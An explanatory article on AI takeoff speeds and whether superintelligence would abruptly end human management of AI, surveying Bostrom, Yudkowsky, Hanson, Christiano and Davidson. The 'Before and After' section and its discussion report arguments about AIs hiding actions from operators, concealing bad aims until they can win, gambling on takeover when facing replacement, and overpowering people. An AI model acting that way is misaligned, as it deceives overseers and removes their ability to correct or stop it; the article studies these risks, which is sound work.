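# Superintelligence and whether the end of human management of AI would be a sudden break

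## What AGI, superintelligence and human management of AI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, such as writing, calculating, planning and learning new skills. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far better than people at virtually all of them. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out to build AGI. For now, people manage AI systems. They set the systems' goals, check their work and can switch them off. Some researchers expect the move from AGI to ASI to end that management in a sudden break. Others expect fast but continuous change, slow change under lasting human control, or a gradual loss of control that nobody could date.

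Some of this disagreement comes from how forecasters define the terms. A forecaster who defines AGI as matching the best human experts, and superintelligence as slightly exceeding them, will expect a short time between the two. Another who defines AGI as matching the median person, and superintelligence as exceeding whole research fields, will expect a longer time, even if both forecasters have the same beliefs about the technology.

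### Where AGI begins

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. That definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses this with a scale that rates how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks.

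Its five levels of performance are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than every human). The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with literate, fluent adults. A general system has a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and a general system at the Superhuman level is ASI. Physical work does not count toward the rating. A system that could do the cognitive tasks qualifies even if no employer uses it, so AGI on this definition could arrive in a laboratory well before anyone outside noticed a change.

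Other definitions of AGI require more capability. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that Morris and colleagues place at their Exceptional level. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at levels that match or exceed top human capability. A system that met Aguirre's standard would already be close to superintelligence on the DeepMind scale.

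*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because human competence itself reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This is a strong objection to naming the day AGI arrives. It is weaker when a median person is compared with a system that outperforms whole research fields, since choosing a different person would hardly change so wide a gap.

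### How far above people superintelligence lies

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

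The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed could find one fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would save much less. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. This affects how long the transition to superintelligence takes, because a large, well-organised crowd of human-level AIs might count as a superintelligence before any single member did, and could then work on building the other two forms.

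Google DeepMind has since raised its threshold for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) keeps AGI at roughly the level of the median person but places superintelligence above large organisations. A superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. For twenty thousand experts, that means surpassing the result of 200,000 years of labour in about one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, the threshold would rise as people's tools improved, and in the extreme case a human team could pass any test by building a superintelligence to do the work.

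Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. This bar may be much higher, because people using AI could keep contributing long after AI had overtaken people without it. The DeepMind group decides against this definition, partly because the name could mislead. Even if people had no thinking left to add, someone would still have to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile. But the definition is arguably more useful for the question of human management, because it identifies when human help stops improving the work, which a comparison with 2010-era experts does not.

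Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI has talked about superintelligence as a system more intelligent than all humans put together, which is an even higher bar. Writers use "from AGI to superintelligence" both for the tiny gap between a top expert and a system slightly better than every individual, and for the enormous gap between the median person and a system that outthinks humanity combined.

### Intelligence as a continuum

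Loose thresholds matter little to Genewein and colleagues, because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They take the idea from the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The score covers every task that a computer program could pose, where each task is an environment that responds to an agent's actions and gives rewards. An agent's score is its average reward across all these tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a task halves that task's weight.

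A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It treats every computable world as a hypothesis, updates the probabilities as observations come in, and plans to maximize its expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, but programs can approximate AIXI, and more computing power brings them closer. AGI and superintelligence are ranges on the same scale, which has no natural boundary where either begins and no point that marks the human level.

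Progress on a continuous scale need not be continuous, however, since a new model could score far above the last one. An average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours, as the DeepMind group acknowledges.

### What digital minds gain from more computing power

The same group thinks it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least where many AIs work together, because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power:

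- They take in and put out information faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They think faster, or follow more lines of thought in parallel.
- They can have far larger working memories and memorise far more.
- They can move to newer or more efficient computers.
- Operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause, back up and restart the copies.
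- Copies can share experience directly. Identical systems can even pool the raw adjustments that each one makes as it learns.

People benefit from faster computers too, but a brain cannot copy itself or run at double speed. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's comparison, in which digital components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster.

The ability to copy AI systems matters most for what happens just after AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger investment and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each present-day AI instance than there are people alive. The owner of the first AGI would therefore have something closer to a workforce than to one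 median employee. That workforce's collective intelligence would depend on how it was organised, and the returns from adding copies may diminish quickly because larger groups need more coordination. Some work is also hard to speed up. Experiments on living organisms or economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely, and construction takes time and energy.

### Why "human level" is not one moment

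AI systems approach the human level unevenly across skills, which researchers call jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure it by a system's distance from the human average on each task, in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people vary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 1.99 above the expert average on a mathematics test, in roughly the top 3%, but 1.02 below the human average on a test of visual reasoning, in roughly the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both, by 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 in visual reasoning. The comparison covers only two tests and uses a different human group for each, but the systems still passed the average of their comparison group at different times in different skills.

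An overall percentage can hide uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, and both scores combine strong general knowledge, writing and mathematics with serious weaknesses in other areas, including memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also divides human cognition into separate abilities that an AGI should match.

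By late 2026 the contrast had become extreme. In September, OpenAI's AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under an outside force. This had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups, followed in November. Genewein and colleagues also list that proof among the feats of current AI. Few professional mathematicians ever solve such prominent problems.

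*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on ordinary paid work. It contains 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 the best published score was 41.3%, listed for Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The same page lists 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

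Whether 41.3% is above human level depends on which humans the system is compared with. Probably no single person could match professionals on two-fifths of projects across 23 kinds of work, so the system is far ahead of the median individual. But it still fails on most of the work when compared with the professionals as a group. The index leaves out physical labour and projects that require dealing with other people, so it probably overstates AI's ability to do whole jobs. It also leaves out some software work, where AI is strong, because reviewers could not easily assess it.

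### The layers of human management

Human management of AI covers everything people do to run AI systems. Splitting this work into six layers is useful because AI is more involved in some than in others. Reviewing, approving and stopping make up oversight, the part that can catch and correct mistakes. Most of the examples below are Anthropic's descriptions of its own product.

| Layer | What people do | What AI already does in part |
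|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Decide what a system is for and what counts as success | Turns loosely defined problems into concrete tasks |
| Choosing projects | Decide which work gets time and computing power | Tries one change after another in a research loop, towards a goal that people set |
| Doing | Carry out the work | Works for days on engineering problems and directs hundreds of subordinate AI agents |
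| Reviewing | Check the results | Tests its own work and flags results that do not reproduce |
| Approving | Permit an action or a release | Screens requests on biology and cybersecurity and passes many of them to weaker models |
| Stopping | Halt, change or withdraw a system | Blocks individual requests |

AI has gone furthest in doing the work itself. In 2026, it moved Bun, a software project of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI has taken over only part of the reviewing. A model can test its own code, but someone or something else still has to check the model. Mazeika and colleagues relied on human reviewers because no automated system in 2025 could judge such varied products. People still make the largest decisions in the table, such as what a system is for and whether to release it.

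Researchers disagree about whether greater ability pushes people out of these layers. In the Levels of AGI paper, Morris and colleagues separate capability from autonomy, which they grade from no AI at all through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher grades possible but doesn't dictate them, and people may prefer a lower grade for safety, teaching or enjoyment. Citing the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, they add that high automation can coexist with high human control. Aguirre rejects this for superhuman general systems, arguing that people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict. The two positions differ over an assumption in the scale, whose top grade presupposes an agent that behaves as people intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them. If developers cannot build such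 an agent, people cannot give a system full autonomy and still control it.

### Speed, jumps and control

People who talk about a "sudden break" often merge three questions: whether the change is fast, whether it is discontinuous, and whether human control ends with it.

Speed is measured in calendar time, and Bostrom classifies takeoffs, or transitions to superintelligence, by how long they take. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Something that grows tenfold every year becomes a thousand times larger in three years, which is very fast but involves no jump because the growth stays on trend. If a technology that has been improving by 2% a year improves by 20% in a single step, the gain is modest, but it is a jump because about nine years of ordinary progress arrive at once.

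The Remote Labor Index shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is fast, and the last part of it, from about 21% to 41.3% between one leading model and the next, might also be a jump. But each project is graded pass or fail, so a small gain in quality can move many projects from fail to pass at once, and a steady improvement in quality would look much the same.

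People could keep or lose control of AI whether it advances suddenly or gradually. After an abrupt jump, they might remain in charge if they gave the new system little autonomy and could still check and stop it. Over decades of smooth, slow change, they might lose control by giving up one layer of management after another as their own contribution no longer seemed worth the delay. Speed still affects the odds of keeping control, because people with weeks to notice mistakes will correct fewer of them than people with years.

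## The case for a sudden break

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the classic argument for a sudden break in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). By an ultraintelligent machine Good meant one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument runs as follows:

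1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers in turn, and the process repeats.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also wrote that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early.

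Good's premises don't determine how large each improvement would be, so they are consistent with progress that levels off as well as with an explosion. Suppose the first machine beats its human designers by 10 points on some scale of design ability. If each later gain is half the one before (5, 2.5 and so on), the total never reaches 20 and progress levels off. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the last, the result is an explosion, with a total of about 159 points after ten generations and 573 after twenty.

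### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of the sudden break. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treats the size of these gains as the central open question, asking what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He introduces the problem through the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

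The behavior of that reactor depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away. When it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's team stacked up uranium bricks and then drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and settled. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, until the team shut the reactor down. At that point k was 1.0006. The physics was the same on both sides of the threshold, but a slight increase in k had turned a reaction that leveled off into one that grew exponentially.

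The reactor also shows that growth past a threshold can be slow. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this and moved the rod carefully. Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers don't understand intelligence well enough to know where the threshold lies or how quickly AI would advance beyond it.

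Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually, much as people have reinvested discoveries in the world economy for centuries. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or acquires existing computers, so it can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories. These quick reinvestments correspond to the immediate neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction.

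Yudkowsky says that the reactor is a simple starting case, not an argument by analogy. It shows that smooth inputs can produce an abrupt result, but it gives no estimate of k for AI. In the explosion scenario, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solved protein structure prediction after greatly improving itself, as a step toward building molecular machines. But DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a narrow system that could not improve itself, largely solved that problem in 2020.

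### Bostrom's equation

Whether self-improvement sustains itself is one matter, and how long it takes is another. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* addresses the timing with a simple equation, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain in intelligence requires. The equation is true by definition, so all the predictions come from further claims about how optimisation power and recalcitrance will change. Bostrom gives no unit for measuring intelligence.

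In Bostrom's classification, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, people would have no time to pass a law or hold many meetings.

Capability can rise suddenly without a sudden increase in effort. Suppose a team puts in a steady 10 units of effort a month, and recalcitrance halves with every 10 points of capability gained. The third column below shows how long each step takes. The last column adds help from the system itself, which raises total effort to 20 units a month once capability reaches 40, and to 40 units once it reaches 50.

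| Capability | Effort needed per point | Months at steady effort | Months if the system helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 to 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 to 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 to 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 to 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 to 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

After two years of steady work, the team reaches 20 points. It gains the next 40 in seven and a half months without working any harder. With the system's help, the final step takes about four days.

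The result reverses if recalcitrance rises. If it doubled at each step, as it might in a mature technology where people have already made the easy discoveries, a team with steady effort would slow down just as dramatically. A system that doubled the total effort at each step would only keep the pace constant. So anyone arguing for a fast takeoff has to show either that recalcitrance falls or that effort grows faster than recalcitrance.

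Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, might be low near the human level. Researchers might have everything in place except one insight, and then find it. A project might buy many times more hardware, or its AI might quickly read everything on the internet. *Superintelligence 6* argues that developers have probably used up such easy gains before they reach human-level AI. This has proved correct for reading, at least, since language models learn from much of the internet at the start of their training, long before they are good at most jobs.

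The stronger argument is that the effort going into improving AI could grow quickly. Promising AI attracts money and researchers, and a capable AI can then contribute to the work. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system itself drives most of its further improvement. After that, each gain in ability also increases the effort available for the next. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though a slow one remains possible.

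Crossover may be hard to reach, however. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement would come only 0.05% faster. Google would be near crossover only if its products did almost all of its employees' work, so that a 10% improvement made the whole company nearly 10% more productive. *Superintelligence 6* also criticizes Bostrom's chapter because, in its view, the chapter never shows that a single project would grow to that point. Extra money may not help much either. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, yet several measures of progress in the field kept to almost the same trend, although *Superintelligence 6* is based on only a brief look at these figures.

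### The evidence from human evolution

Nobody has measured the recalcitrance of general intelligence directly, so Yudkowsky argues from the one known case in which general intelligence developed, human evolution. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compare human and chimpanzee brains in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two brains have the same main structures. The human brain is three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but it has no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet people went to the moon and chimpanzees made no progress towards it.

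Yudkowsky also uses this history as evidence that successive advances in intelligence don't take exponentially more work. If they did, human evolution should have slowed down sharply, but he notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" but reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis.

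Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, has given the most influential reply, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argues that evolution favoured whatever helped individual chimpanzees survive and reproduce, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on to later generations. Small changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at building a culture, and eventually science and technology, long before evolution favoured those changes. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. They would probably find such improvements early and add them one by one, which would make progress smoother.

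*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds this plausible but far from conclusive, for two reasons. One is that culture may become useful abruptly even under steady selection. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. So if a species slowly became better at copying, its culture would grow faster and faster.

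The other reason is that AI developers can also miss simple improvements. Many researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers today don't design a neural network's details by hand. A training process adjusts the network until it scores well on tasks they set, but those tasks may differ from the abilities they want, much as evolution selected for something other than those abilities. An insight that makes better use of computing power would also cause a larger jump if someone found it late, when developers had far more computing power. The author estimates only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change, and calls the estimate very rough.

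Christiano's reply substantially weakens the comparison as a forecast. Evolution ran only once, it selected for different things than AI developers do, and the "sudden" change in our lineage took millions of years. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that AIs have had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning, so the thresholds that mattered for our ancestors may not matter for AI. But the comparison is still evidence against assuming that a mind with nearly all the parts of a better one must have nearly all of its effects.

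### Whether one project could pull far ahead

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these ideas with the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. They called a very fast takeoff "foom". They debated the subject again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed, mainly about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

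Hanson later summarised Yudkowsky's claim in *Foom Debate, Again*. Yudkowsky held that an AI that can change its own mental architecture has such a powerful advantage that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could become able to take over the world in something like a weekend. Hanson objected that the rest of the world is also innovating as well as it can. A small project would have to become better at innovation than all its competitors together, and Hanson saw no reason why it should. People have long used tools to make better tools. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed computer tools that would rapidly improve themselves in this way, and no explosion followed.

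In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson connects this objection to the usual pattern of innovation. Software normally improves through many separate advances, which come from many teams and spread between firms. A project with a hundredth of the world's researchers would then find roughly a hundredth of the advances and depend on others for the rest. If human-level AI follows the same pattern, no team will get very far in front. For a local explosion to happen, a small team that shares little would have to find innovations far larger and more general than any in the past. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which Hanson describes this as one big innovation in AI architecture.

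Yudkowsky answers that economic history is a poor guide to AI growth because human brains stayed the same throughout it. People profited from inventing farming, science and computers, but they couldn't use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so on this view its growth would be faster than past economic growth. Hanson accepts that better mental architecture would help but doubts that it matters so much more than the many small improvements that accompany it.

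So far Hanson has been right about who builds advanced AI. The leading systems come from large, well-funded companies that compete closely, and no basement project competes with them. One company can still have a considerable lead over the others, as on the Remote Labor Index, but that is far short of outperforming the rest of the world.

Human management could still end abruptly without a single winner, because several companies might cross the same threshold within months of one another. Even Hanson's forecasts leave people little time. Yudkowsky cites his prediction that an economy run on computer copies of human brains would double every month to a year, while the world economy now takes decades to double.

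### Before and after

A jump in ability would not by itself end human management, so Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate argument about control. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide the development of AI into two periods. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change it. After, a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. The argument has four steps:

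1. Developers can safely test their methods only on AIs from the first period.
2. AIs in the second period have a real option that the tested AIs lacked, which is to overpower people.
3. The methods must therefore work under conditions in which nobody has tried them.
4. If they fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the shift to superintelligence to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. People could first make Bob a mock dictator to see whether he abuses his power, but he would know that they were watching and could still remove him. His good behaviour would therefore reveal little about what he would do with a real army.

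To learn how an AI would act with real power, developers might try to convince it during a test that it really could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on AIs that are weak enough to fool. Researchers might instead learn to read an AI's thoughts and predict its behavior, but the prediction would rely on a theory nobody had tested on an AI with that much power. The AI might also have designed successors whose minds work differently. Having several superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time.

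Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but say their conclusion holds even if AI improves slowly, provided it eventually surpasses people. The break they describe is the point at which people can no longer recover from a mistake, and it could come even if AI's abilities grow smoothly. Yudkowsky has added that a small gain in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would have good reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't, but an AI that could hide everything would no longer have that reason.

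Critics question whether there is a single dividing line. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book dwells on nuclear and space accidents and passes over the many reactors that worked and spacecraft that returned. One reply in the discussion of that review argues that companies will release many generations of AI rather than go directly from a mock dictator to a real one. Each generation will have somewhat more ability and responsibility, progressing from an intern's work to managing whole teams. If AIs were developing a tendency to deceive people, some would presumably do it badly at first, and people would see increasingly large failures. These warnings would be absent only if AIs that still made mistakes at everything else hid their intentions perfectly. If disaster came anyway, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all" rather than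 because they had only one.

Others in the same discussion answer that visible failures may not help enough. Developers already see failures and often patch the symptom without understanding the cause. A method that removes all the deception developers can detect may leave an AI that deceives only when it can win. A capable AI with bad aims would also have little reason to reveal them early, unless it feared a later AI would replace it and decided to gamble on a 10% chance of success.

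The four-step argument establishes that no test can fully reproduce the situation in which an AI could really take over, but not that methods which worked before will fail there. Engineers often rely on designs outside the conditions in which they tested them, and one participant in the discussion remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The new conditions matter less if bad aims would show up in weaker AIs, because people would then get many chances to learn, and more of them if progress is slow. If AIs hide such aims until they can act on them, the end of human control could be sudden even after years of apparently good behaviour.

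### The answer to smooth progress

AI's recent record seems to count against a sudden break. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks these systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that progress can look smooth on a graph and still have abrupt effects. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the result shocked much of the world, although researchers could afterwards draw a graph showing that Go programs had been improving all along.

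Other defenders of the view reply that they expected the break only once AI was good enough at AI research to improve itself, so they never predicted earlier jumps, though at least one admits to finding the smooth progress mildly surprising. They also don't expect faster economic growth to provide a warning. Christiano has predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, but Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until the break, because regulation and slow adoption keep new technology from spreading quickly.

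This answer fits the 2008 debate, which was about self-improvement from the start. It also means that smooth progress before AI could do much research is weak evidence for either side. Progress as AI takes over research is much better evidence, and the largest effects could come late. Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their normal speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come as the last human tasks disappeared, and those might well include reviewing and approving what the AIs had done. Sceptics doubt that automating the final fraction of a percent would have any special effect, and experiments and computing power would limit the pace well before research became instantaneous.

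## The case for fast but continuous change

Many forecasters expect AI to pass through every level of ability between present systems and superintelligence, but to do so within months or a few years. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. If these forecasters are right, people will see a weaker version of each dangerous ability before the strong one, though perhaps only shortly before.

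### The weaker version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the classic statement of this view, rests on two claims. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. Therefore, by the time extremely powerful AI arrives, very powerful AI will already have transformed the economy and the balance of military power. Christiano thinks this pattern has held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

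The same reasoning counters several arguments for a sudden break. If an AGI can improve itself, a weaker AI could already have done so more slowly. If training a much larger model produces a leap, somebody will probably have trained a medium-sized one first.

The second claim is more doubtful, because a slightly worse system can be much less useful. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one error ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Usefulness rises continuously with accuracy here, but developers might pass through the whole range in one or two releases, leaving the intermediate systems little time to change anything.

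### A test in world output

Christiano's forecast that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year can also be used to test the two views against each other. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough. History may also be a poor guide to AI, because no earlier technology could do research.

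A more serious problem is that output may lag behind ability. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows quickly, it hardly shows in the total until it is about to dominate. AI could then improve gradually for years with almost no visible effect on economic figures before they suddenly surged.

A reply to that post, evidently from Christiano, calculates when this would happen. The calculation assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table extends the calculation to several growth rates, with human output held constant.

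| Growth of AI output per year | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If AI output grows threefold, the economy needs only a little extra human output to pass Christiano's test, but with tenfold growth it fails by a wide margin, even though AI output has followed a smooth curve.

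AI companies' revenue has recently grown more than threefold a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold a year. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. They expected this growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold in their forecast.

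Revenue is only a rough guide to output, and the simple model leaves out some things that would slow growth. People and AIs may produce more together than they would separately, which would bring some of the growth forward. New chips and large experiments take time, and investment cannot keep multiplying. But companies might put most of their AIs to work on AI research, where few people work, and so speed up progress long before AI matched the human workforce as a whole. In his reply, Christiano raises the probability of failing the test from 30% to 40–50%, but assigns nearly all of that to scenarios that fail it narrowly. He gives much more abrupt scenarios less than 10%.

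The test therefore gives poor warning, because it measures how quickly AI enters the economy. A smooth takeoff in ability could be nearly over before statisticians saw a four-year doubling.

### Davidson's model

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI takeoff that separates AI's abilities from their economic effect. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains the main findings. Davidson measures takeoff from "20%-AI", which could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), to "100%-AI", which could do all of them as well as a human professional. This measure doesn't depend on whether employers actually use the AI.

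The model measures progress in effective compute, so a better algorithm counts as extra computing power. It works as follows:

1. **Requirement.** Davidson guesses how much computing it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. The median guess is 10^36 arithmetic operations.
2. **Gap.** Davidson's best guess is that 100%-AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI. The model fills in the levels between them.
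3. **Inputs.** Spending on training runs, chip research and software research rises, and rises faster as AI's value becomes obvious. Standard growth models from economics turn the research spending into better chips and algorithms.
4. **Automation.** As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including tasks in chip and software research.
5. **Feedback.** The extra research raises effective compute faster, which lets AI do still more tasks, and the model repeats steps 3 to 5.

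AI speeds up AI research well before it can do all of it. Davidson's cautious guess is that when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, it will also do 20% of those in AI research, and progress will be about 1.3 times as fast. A bolder guess is 40% of the research tasks and 1.8 times the speed. In the simulations, the feedback from AI speeding up its own development shortens the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

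The size of the gap in step 2 is hard to know. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and an artificial network three times larger, trained on three times as much data, needs about ten times the computing. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human tasks even with training, the gap might be only tenfold. But this estimate treats intelligence as a single scale, and machines often do part of a job by methods that don't help with the rest. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to a machine that could do everything. Astral Codex Ten gives the model's full range for the gap as tenfold to a billionfold.

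Davidson gave these probabilities for the length of the takeoff in 2023, on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2100, and warned that they were not robust:

| From 20% to 100% of | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research | – | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy, if AGI needs about 10^31 operations | – | 40% | 70% | 90% |

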